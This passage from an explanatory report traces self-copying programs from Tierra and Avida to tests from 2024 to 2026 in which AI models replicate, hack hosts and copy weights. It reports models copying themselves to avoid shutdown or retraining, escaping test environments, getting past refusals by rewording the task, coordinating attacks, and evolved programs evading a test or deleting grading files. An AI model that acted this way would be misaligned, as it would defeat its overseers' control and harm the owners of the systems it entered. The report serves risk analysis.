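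Even so, the programs did not keep the ability to choose a destination. Ray (1997), in *Results*, describes three tests between November 1996 and January 1997, each lasting a few days on about 140 machines. Every time, the sensing part degenerated and the programs ended up with one kind of cell, sending copies to more or less random machines. This was a poor way to migrate because a program died if it was sent to a machine where Tierra was asleep, and 37 percent of the readings in the December test came from such machines.

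Part of the explanation was a mistake by the researchers. Ray's colleague Joseph Hart found bugs in the sensing system, and the sensing cells survived in a new test that began on 3 November 1997. Blakeslee's *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* reported three cases in which programs had duplicated a section of code and the two copies had begun to diverge. Biologists think this process helped produce complex animals.

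The gains were small compared with what Ray had hoped for. In *Evolution of Complexity*, he reports that the number of cell types rose from two to three because two groups of cells came to share the sensing. He called this a first indication that the network could produce the kind of increase he wanted. He also wrote that the original Tierra always ended in permanent stasis, and that no evidence yet showed whether digital evolution could approach biological evolution.

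In *Tierra Tutorial*, Ray and Hart (1999) blamed the public reserve's delay on slow network connections and the need to control who joined during testing. They hoped to release the network version by summer 2000 and then run tests on thousands of machines. *Welcome to the Tierra home page* dates a release of the network version to March 2004, nine years after Ray's original proposal.

### An attempt to use self-deletion

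At the first workshop, Shimomura had warned that an outsider might take over the reserve's computing power. Manor Askenazi tried to find out whether this was possible. He planned to introduce programs that copied themselves very fast, drove out the existing population and then deleted themselves, leaving the memory free for programs that did useful work.

*Manor Askenazi's efforts to subvert Tierra* (Ray, 1996) reports that the plan had failed by June 1996 because self-deletion evolved away before the takeover was complete. A mutant that failed to delete itself would keep making copies after its relatives had gone. Ray's report is short and gives no numbers, but the result is what one would expect from selection.

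Selection could defeat a kill switch, such as the stop message at Xerox, in the same way. If copies vary and some lose the code that responds to the signal, the signal will remove only the others, and the survivors can multiply. Ray could still end a Tierra run by shutting down the simulator, which did not evolve.

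## Avida and later experiments in digital evolution

Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown started building Avida, a computer system for evolution experiments, at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Like Tierra, it runs self-copying programs that mutate and compete. Its builders wanted experiments they could control, measure and repeat. In one experiment, Ofria tried to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He failed twice because versions evolved that ran differently during his tests. Some later researchers started from random code instead of a hand-written ancestor, and others had a language model write the mutations.

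### How Avida differs from Tierra

In 1992, Adami began using Tierra to try to evolve programs that could solve mathematical problems, without prescribing a method. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida* that Adami monitored the numbers each program read and produced. If an output was the sum of two inputs, he gave the program extra processor time, and it could use any time left after the calculation to copy itself faster. Programs evolved to do some simple tasks this way, but Tierra was too limited for the experiments he had in mind.

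| | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Shared, so a program could run its neighbours' code | Separate for each program |
| Location | A block of the shared memory | Usually a cell in a grid, with eight neighbours |
| Processor time | Equal turns, or more for longer programs | More for programs that perform set tasks |
| Death | A routine removed programs when memory filled up | A new program replaces one in a nearby cell |

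Parasites like Tierra's can't arise because each program has its own memory. The grid slows the spread of a successful program because each copy can go only into a nearby cell, which keeps the population slightly more varied.

In Avida's default set-up, a program dies only when a new one takes its cell. Ofria and Wilke warn that a whole population can therefore lose the ability to copy itself and still persist.

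Like Ray, Avida's builders wanted a second example of evolution to compare with life on Earth. They also wanted to do things that are impossible with living organisms, such as reversing every mutation that has no effect and no others. They were drawn to its speed too, because a desktop computer could take 10,000 programs through 20,000 generations in a day, while a similar experiment with bacteria had taken more than a decade.

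### Evolving the hardest logic function

Darwin argued that complicated organs such as the eye must have evolved through simpler stages. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether a complex ability could evolve this way. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. The ancestor used 15 of its instructions to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. About one copy in five contained a mutation, and each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations.

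Programs could get extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The two simplest each doubled a program's processor time, while the hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 elsewhere. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. With 26 possible instructions at each position, the chance of producing that exact sequence at random is about one in 10²⁷.

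| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No single simpler function was essential, but EQU never evolved in the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU. Those populations produced an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions, so they did not fail for lack of chances. With only 50 populations, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

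In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the ability depended on an earlier harmful mutation. In one of these populations, the one Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the mutation just before EQU appeared had cut the program's replication rate by more than half. When they reversed that mutation in the first program able to perform EQU, the program lost the ability.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, which is fair, but they also chose how large the rewards were. Because the rewards multiplied, a program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million times as much processor time as an equally long program that performed none. Outside the laboratory, each intermediate step would have to help self-copying software spread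 for some other reason.

Discover (2005) reported that Ofria repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that programs processed. EQU evolved in every trial and took a fifth of the time. He suspected that scarcity let several types of program coexist and so gave evolution more starting points.

### The programs that "played dead"

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers running them. One account came from Ofria, who was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. A program can succeed at these rates because it performs tasks and so copies itself faster, or because mutations do it less harm. Ofria wanted to study only the second effect.

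He therefore set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and left the rest in the population. Replication rates should never have risen under this rule, but after a while they started to climb.

Ofria eventually found the cause. Programs in the main population received random numbers to process, but the test used the same numbers every time. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test numbers, so the test did not detect that they had become faster. In the main population, they received other numbers, performed the tasks and copied themselves at full speed.

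The programs did not need to understand the test or intend to deceive anyone, although Discover wrote that they had "tricked" Ofria and he described them as deciding to "play dead". Suppose one mutant performs a useful task whatever numbers it receives. The test detects the improvement, so the system deletes the mutant. A second mutant performs the same task only for some numbers, which happen not to include the test numbers. The test finds no improvement, so this mutant survives and its descendants multiply.

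Random mutation produced many kinds of program. Ofria's rule removed the fast copiers that the test could identify, so the only fast copiers left to reproduce were the ones it missed. He had meant to select against all fast copying, but his rule removed only programs that copied quickly when given one particular set of numbers.

Ofria first tried to fix this by giving the test the same random mix of numbers as the main population. This slowed the problem but did not stop it, because programs evolved that performed a task only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing, so the probability of catching ten such mutants in a row would be only 1 in 1,024. One survivor could start a fast-growing line, and its exact copies would not have to pass again, because the system tested programs only when they mutated.

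Ofria eventually fixed the problem by removing the separate test, so that programs could no longer survive by copying themselves slowly there and quickly elsewhere. He instead tracked replication rates along each line of descent and immediately deleted any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The account gives no figures for how many populations evolved this way or how long it took. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such results are. But the mechanism is simple, and other stories in the collection describe similar ones. In one, researchers evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to it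 and its competitors.

Defenders who remove only the copies they can detect could put similar pressure on any self-copying software that varies on its own. Worms and botnets like Mirai changed only when people rewrote them, and Lenski and colleagues drew the same distinction between computer viruses and Avida's programs. Ofria nevertheless told Discover that he expected harmful viruses to evolve some day. Lenski was not worried about Avida's programs escaping because, like Tierra's, they could run only inside their simulator.

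### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both started with a hand-written program that copied itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without one. They filled 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, with random values. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions in their language, BFF. In each round, or epoch, they joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited time, and separated the two halves again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers never scored, added or removed programs.

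The researchers checked whether a self-copying program had taken over by compressing the whole collection, since many copies of the same sequence compress to a smaller size than random values do. A self-copier took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. In another 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs each, this happened three times, so a successful self-copier was rarely there from the start.

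Even when the researchers planted a working, hand-written self-copier among the random programs, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22 percent of runs. A lone self-copier, like a worm that has infected only one machine, can easily disappear by chance. Here, that happens when a partner's code overwrites it.

Takeovers remained common without random mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and one another. Two of them have since helped to revise that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested whether individual programs could copy themselves, so they could detect the first self-copier even if it never spread. They then compared BFF with generating programs at random.

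| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| BFF programs modifying one another | 5 million |
| Random values, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random values, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helped because it is the length of a program, which made it easier to copy code to the right place in the partner. Random generation was much faster than BFF, but only after researchers who knew the language had adjusted the odds. Without that adjustment, it was about six times slower. The comparison shows that interaction between programs is not an especially powerful way to find a self-copier, but a self-copier needs interaction to spread because it has to write its code over other programs.

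The choice of programming language also matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction. The shortest self-copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long. No self-copier arose by itself, even after billions of program runs, although one that they planted often spread quickly. They suspect that self-copiers are less likely to appear in languages where the shortest one is long.

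Self-copiers did appear among 16-byte programs in the language of a real processor, the Z80. This result counts against Ray's view that programs in a real computer's language might hardly evolve at all. But the Z80 programs ran in a simulator that kept faulty memory addresses from causing errors, and a program only had to copy itself into the space next to it. A worm has to get into another computer, which takes far more code.

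In *Computational Life*, as in Tierra, programs could succeed just by copying themselves. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a system that also favours useful work, as Avida does. The system let programs that solved mathematical problems interact with others more often, but left all copying to the programs themselves. Over a million epochs, self-copying and problem-solving consistently evolved together from random code. Programs that solved problems but could not copy themselves did not last, because self-copiers overwrote them.

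### Core War with a language model

Random changes usually break a program for Core War, the game in which programs try to disable one another in a shared memory. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) replaced random mutation with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They gave it a short manual for the game's language and had it write new programs or revise existing ones. They then used simulated battles to decide which versions to keep.

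The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. The model's first attempts, before any evolution, beat 1.7 percent of the human programs on average. After 1,000 rounds of revision and selection for each opponent, the evolved programs as a group could beat or tie 96 percent. But a single evolved program could beat or tie only 28 percent on average, because most had become good at defeating one particular opponent.

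Kumar and colleagues then changed the goal so that each new program had to compete in an environment containing a growing collection of earlier winners. Programs evolved this way did better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and one of the best beat 80 percent of them. Across 96 separate runs, the winners' performance against different opponents also became more alike, although their code did not. This tendency was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

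The most successful programs usually ran many processes at once, so an opponent had to stop every one of them to win.

The way these programs changed falls between Tierra and Mirai. The language model suggested changes meant to improve a program, as a human programmer would, but it did not receive the results of the battles. Selection determined which changes lasted. The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer models could do.

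### Small worlds without real defenders

These experiments ran in very little memory. The BFF programs occupied about eight megabytes in total, and a Core War memory typically has 8,000 locations. The simulators were also designed to make copying easy and to reward it. Programs could spread without breaking through any security, which a worm has to do, and the lineages that left the most copies filled the memory.

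Competition between programs also differs from a defence that people keep improving. In *Digital Red Queen*, new programs evolved to defeat earlier winners, which did not change. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs adapt at once, which would be closer to real computer security.

Ofria came closest to being an adapting defender in these experiments, changing his method twice and eventually succeeding. He could pause the whole world, examine every program and delete any of them immediately. The defenders who fought Conficker could do none of this on other people's computers. But the programs Ofria faced changed only through random mutation, while Conficker's developers released a new version designed to get around the blocking of their domains.

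## AI systems tested for self-replication, 2024 to 2026

Researchers have also tested whether AI models can copy themselves onto ordinary computers, outside a simulator like Tierra. Several can, if someone tells them to and the target machines are poorly protected. There is less evidence about whether a model would do so unasked, and almost none about whether its copies would survive attempts to remove them.

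### What a copy needs

A language model can't operate a computer by itself. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model and harness together make up an AI agent. A complete copy of an agent includes the harness and the model weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The copy needs a machine that can run them, usually one with a powerful graphics processor (GPU). The weights of one model in these tests took up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm.

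An agent built on an open-weight model can copy everything it needs to run, because anyone can download the weights. Claude and GPT models run on servers that their developers control, and an agent built on one of these models normally has no access to the weights. It can copy its harness to another machine, but that copy stops working if the developer blocks its access to the model.

Early evaluations tested the parts of self-replication separately. RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, covered obtaining resources, copying out model weights, setting them up on a new machine and staying there. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many components but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

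### The Fudan test

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They told 32 AI systems, each built on a different open-weight model, to create a working copy of themselves on a second machine. The copy had to run independently of the original and respond to a greeting.

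The researchers supplied the credentials for the second machine, so the systems did not have to break in. Both machines were isolated environments on one powerful server, and the systems' files included scripts for starting the model. A system still had to identify its own files, move them, install missing software and get everything running.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two succeeded seven times each. A model with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate from 35 to 93 percent. A system that failed every time could still have had a success rate of up to 31 percent, so more than 11 of the systems may have been capable of the task.

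OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could do only a few of the important parts of replication. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests failed to bring out the models' full abilities. This is plausible, because the Fudan systems did better with models that ranked lower on general benchmarks. But the tasks also differed, for example in how a model obtained a new machine, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

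### Palisade's test: breaking in first

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added a break-in to the test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) built web applications that each had one easily exploited flaw and no other defences. They told the model which machine to attack and instructed it to install a working AI model there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

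Excluding runs in which the model refused, the best success rate rose from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later. The Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that the researchers had placed on the starting machine. Only the Qwen models copied their own weights.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
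|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, especially since Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get around them. But leaving them out changes the result a lot for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs.

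The rise from 6 to 81 percent came mostly from a better ability to move a very large model and get it running. Better hacking contributed little, because the flaws were easy enough for both models to exploit. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of the 36 runs it did not refuse and produced 29 working copies.

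Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They took a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, gave it a new target, and then did the same with a copy it had made. The success rate, again excluding refusals, fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about one time in a thousand. A copy that could keep trying would do much better, since a successful replication took only 30 to 60 minutes.

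In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. One completed chain shows that such spread is possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed.

The targets were unusually favourable because they exposed login details in a way that real websites rarely do, and all had a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding machines with such hardware that a model can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

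### A week on a 33-host network

Guan and colleagues made their AI worm find its own targets. They released it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated servers, workstations and household devices. The worm used a single open-weight model from 2025 that could run on one GPU. It started with no information about the network's layout or the flaws the researchers had planted.

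On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 hosts and placed running copies on 20.4. Guan and colleagues report several percentages for these results, each with a different denominator.

| Published figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 82% | Attempts to identify a host's flaw |
| 44% | Individual attempts to gain full control of a host |
| 73.8% "of the network" exploited | Apparently the 31.3 hosts whose flaws the worm identified; 23.1 hosts are 70% of all 33 |
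| 61.8% of the network replicated to | All 33 hosts |
| 88% self-replication success | Hosts the worm had already taken over |
| 68.8% | 32 attempts, in a separate test, to install the worm together with its model |

The last figure is separate because the copies in the main runs did not run their own models. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the model on a group of GPUs that all the copies shared. The average of 20.4 therefore counts copies of the harness, not complete AI systems. Even in the intended design, only five of the 33 hosts would have run a model. Copies on the other 28 would have sent their requests to infected machines with GPUs, much as older bots depended on a command server.

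The model also had a lot of help from a harness that Guan and colleagues built, which divided the work into stages, kept track of failed approaches and supplied relevant technical guidance. The model kept making errors when it had to set up copies by itself, so they gave it ready-made tools for the job. The 88 percent measures the model and these tools together.

Guan and colleagues' worm differed most from earlier ones in its choice of attacks. WannaCry and NotPetya relied heavily on one exploit, so installing one patch protected many machines from infection over the network. Guan's worm worked out an attack for each host, and the planted weaknesses included bad passwords and configuration mistakes as well as software flaws. The researchers also tested it on three additional hosts whose flaws became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Using published information about those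 flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The worm changed its own code several times after an attempt failed, in some cases to get around local security controls. Unlike Tierra's programs, this worm was code that real computers could run, so Guan and colleagues put their containment outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not alter it.

The worm spread more slowly than the large outbreaks. The number of copies grew at a roughly constant rate at first, then levelled off as the easy targets ran out. The growth-and-removal model predicts that growth will accelerate at first, but a network of 33 hosts may be too small to show this.

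The network was also very vulnerable, since every host had at least one flaw and none ran software that could detect or block an attack. Guan and colleagues say they did not test whether the worm could find rare targets among well-protected machines or persist while defenders were looking for it.

### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Few of the machines that worms usually infect have a powerful GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a post from Anthropic's security research team, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether small open-weight models could replicate without such a GPU. They concluded that these models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices like smart ovens and television boxes.

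In the first experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is typically about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly a thousand words an hour.

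In the third experiment, which tested spreading, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to imitate Android devices, placed a worm on one, and told it to copy itself to the others and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

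According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login. They were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the worm from a separate server and never copied itself. Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound on real-world success and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

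The researchers also tested whether copies could benefit from earlier copies' experience. When small models left notes for their successors, the success rate on the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. Unlike Tierra's programs, which relied on mutation and selection, these copies could directly pass on what they had learned.

The forecast of months assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. On that assumption, Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they say small replicators may be possible "soon after". But matching GLM-5.2 would mean succeeding on eight imitation devices with no login, and spreading among real devices could be much harder.

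They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. By comparison, the number of devices infected by WannaCry doubled every 1.2 hours. They did not test this prediction by releasing a worm onto real devices, but a rough calculation shows why the spread could be slow. If making one copy took 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), the 15 television boxes would need about three days just to generate the text.

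At that speed, ordinary interruptions would be a serious problem. The average Mozi infection lasts about two days. If television boxes dropped out at a similar steady rate, a group of 15 would lose its first box, and the part of the model stored on it, after about three hours on average. A worm could reduce the problem by keeping spare copies or surviving restarts, but spare copies would need more devices.

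A model small enough to run on one device would avoid this problem but might be too unreliable. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the television boxes has, and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal test of a very small model, but replication involves many steps, and a mistake in any of them could stop it.

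### What the critics said

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, gave the most detailed criticism. He objected that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated". He said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a journalist at The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the post a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

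Zhou and Freeman had already acknowledged the missing login and the separate server in their post, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the experiments support a warning that replicators may be months away.

Kurtzer is right that the spreading test involved no hacking and that no model decided to replicate. But an instruction to spread does not weaken a warning about AI worms, since people also deliberately wrote and released earlier worms. The lack of a login is also more realistic than it sounds, since Mirai got into devices using factory-set passwords.

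The separate server is a more serious weakness because the post's main claim is that a replicator could do without a datacenter. In one experiment, a small model set up an AI model on cheap hardware. In another, a medium-sized model ran on such hardware, and in a third, a large model elsewhere directed the spread, but no single system did all three. The experiments make the forecast worth taking seriously, but its timing depends on when small models can reliably do what they could not yet do.

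### Replication that nobody asked for

In all the tests described so far, people told the models to replicate. Pan and colleagues also ran a test where the instruction did not mention replication. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-72B, a document explaining that an upgrade would permanently shut it down, and told it to keep the system running during the upgrade. The model copied itself to another server.

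Pan and colleagues regard this as evidence that replication can happen spontaneously. The evidence is weak, because copying the old system is a fairly natural way to obey an instruction to keep it running, and because they describe a successful case without saying how often it happened. Still, the result shows that a person could cause replication unintentionally by giving an agent a goal that a copy would help it reach.

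Air and colleagues summarize several other experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

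That gap suggests that the situation matters a great deal. Attempts seem to be much rarer without such a trigger. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' success rate on its replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Spontaneous attempts could still occur elsewhere, particularly as developers give agents longer tasks and more freedom.

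An agent can also release a self-copying program without copying itself. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had deployed self-copying malware against one another. Unless such malware includes the model or a way to reach it, its copies are ordinary worms that would keep spreading or die out without further decisions by the agent.

### Real machines and real defenders

AI models have broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in July. The company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environment online. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a similar case at OpenAI, models had exploited a previously unknown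 flaw to reach the internet.

These cases are evidence that AI systems can break into machines that have no planted flaws, but they don't show that the systems can replicate once inside. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4 could already break in reliably, but it almost always failed to produce a working copy. According to Air and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview did not copy any weights when it escaped from its test environment in an earlier incident.

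Among the four studies, a small demonstration at Fudan came closest to testing resistance to removal. Pan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B to prevent anyone from stopping its program, and it set the program to restart automatically. When they stopped the program by hand, it restarted. Anyone who controlled the machine could have removed both the program and the restart arrangement. BBN's server processes had this kind of host persistence in the early 1970s.

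Air and colleagues argue that defenders may be too slow. A new copy took 30 to 60 minutes in their experiments, while they cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions in general, including ones by people who take care to stay hidden. An AI worm that transfers many gigabytes and keeps a GPU busy may be easier to notice, as the Morris worm was, but this activity might not look suspicious at companies that work with AI, which routinely move large models between machines. None of the four studies included a defender who searched for the copies and removed them, so they measured how fast AI worms replicate under easy conditions but not how fast defenders would remove them.

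## Arguments from worms and botnets to rogue AI

The replication tests did not measure how long an AI system would survive while defenders tried to remove it, so people who write about this often argue from worms and botnets. Some conclude that nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Others think AI models are too big and too expensive to run for the comparison to hold.

### Who makes the comparison

In 2023 the group that became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. The term means an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. In 2024 METR described a threat model called rogue replication, and doubted that authorities could shut down hidden clusters of computers run by capable agents.

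METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the different case of agents running without permission inside AI companies. METR examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected that to change substantially within months.

Segerie (2024) makes the bleakest version of the argument in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He thought that early replicators would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them. But he thought an AI that could pay for its own computers and adapt to avoid detection would be "unkillable", because one surviving copy could spread again. He gave a 60 percent chance that this would lead to a gradual, irreversible loss of control. A later textbook chapter, *The AI Risk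 Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists autonomous replication among five dangerous capabilities.

Other forum writers say that we could not unplug an advanced AI because we have never managed to unplug computer viruses. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, similarly predicted after his group's replication test that "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" once it could copy itself to thousands of computers, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. The article also quotes an expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

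Among the sceptics, Rohlf (2024) took the history of worms most seriously. His *AI Replication* points out that self-copying programs once reached a large share of the internet within hours, then became rare as security improved and attackers came to prefer stealth. He considered autonomous AI replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could then find and exploit software flaws well enough. Models have since overcome that obstacle, as Claude Mythos's 181 working Firefox exploits show, but his points about computing power and money still matter.

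Critics of Segerie's post objected instead that a rogue AI would have to keep hiding from the authorities, with far less computing power than the leading AI companies, while people gave millions of other AI systems important work. On this view, an AI that misbehaves in a trusted position is more dangerous than one in hiding. That may well be right, but this objection is about how much harm a rogue AI could do, not how hard it would be to remove.

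### How an AI model differs from a worm

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, while the model from the replication tests was 119 gigabytes. Uploading the model would take about 26 hours over a home connection at 10 megabits per second, or about 16 minutes over a datacenter connection a hundred times faster. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect such a transfer to produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored company network. This is a good objection for those networks, but many of the machines that botnets infect are in homes where nobody monitors the traffic.

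Computing power is a more lasting constraint. A worm can run on almost any machine with the right flaw, while an AI model needs enough memory to hold its weights. If a leading model took up 5 terabytes, it would need at least 64 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so defenders would have far fewer places to search than they did with Conficker.

An AI that rents its hardware also needs an income. Segerie imagined a GPU that costs $1 an hour and asked whether an AI could earn that much continuously. If it earned $1.50 an hour and a new copy cost $24 to set up, the 50 cents left over each hour would pay for another copy every two days. In the growth-and-removal model, the population would grow only if copies lasted more than two days on average before somebody shut them down.

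Rohlf thought that legitimate online work, such as writing or finding software bugs for rewards, could probably pay for an AI's running costs but not for training new models. Crime pays more. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent those 64 GPUs for almost nine years at Segerie's price. But crime also attracts police, as it did with GameOver Zeus. Sality apparently survived partly because it stole so little, and its estimated $19,000 a year would pay for two GPUs all year, or 64 GPUs for twelve days. A small model could therefore run on as little money as Sality made, while a large one would have to earn enough to risk being noticed.

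Some of the differences make defence harder. Earlier worms changed only when people rewrote them, but an AI agent might adapt by itself. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes research on malware that uses AI to make decisions human hackers have traditionally made. Guan and colleagues' worm made such decisions when it chose a separate attack for each machine.

AI copies might also work together, which ordinary worms can do only in ways their programmers planned. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents divided up work and developed rules for sharing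 infrastructure, although their cooperation sometimes failed and led to conflict. OpenAI had started all of these agents, so the incident is evidence about coordination but not about self-replication.

### "Many copies cannot be stopped"

Segerie argues that defenders have to find every copy, while the AI needs only one to survive. If a cleanup has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, an average of ten copies would survive, and the probability of finding all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

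But the chances are often not independent. Identical copies have identical weaknesses, so whatever stops one may stop all of them. Registering one web address, for example, stopped most of WannaCry's damage. WannaCry and the Morris worm are both used as examples in the forum argument that nobody can unplug a virus, but most sites had removed the Morris worm within two days, and Conficker is a much better example.

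A capable AI might avoid this problem by splitting into dozens or hundreds of separate groups with different hardware and security. People who expect rogue AI to be hard to eradicate compare such groups to insurgencies and hacker networks, which have often survived large efforts against them. Splitting up this way would make the calculation above more realistic, but each group would have to be competent enough to protect itself, and varying the hardware and security would take time and money. The first AI systems to spread would probably be copies of one model with one harness, so what they have in common would matter more than how many there are.

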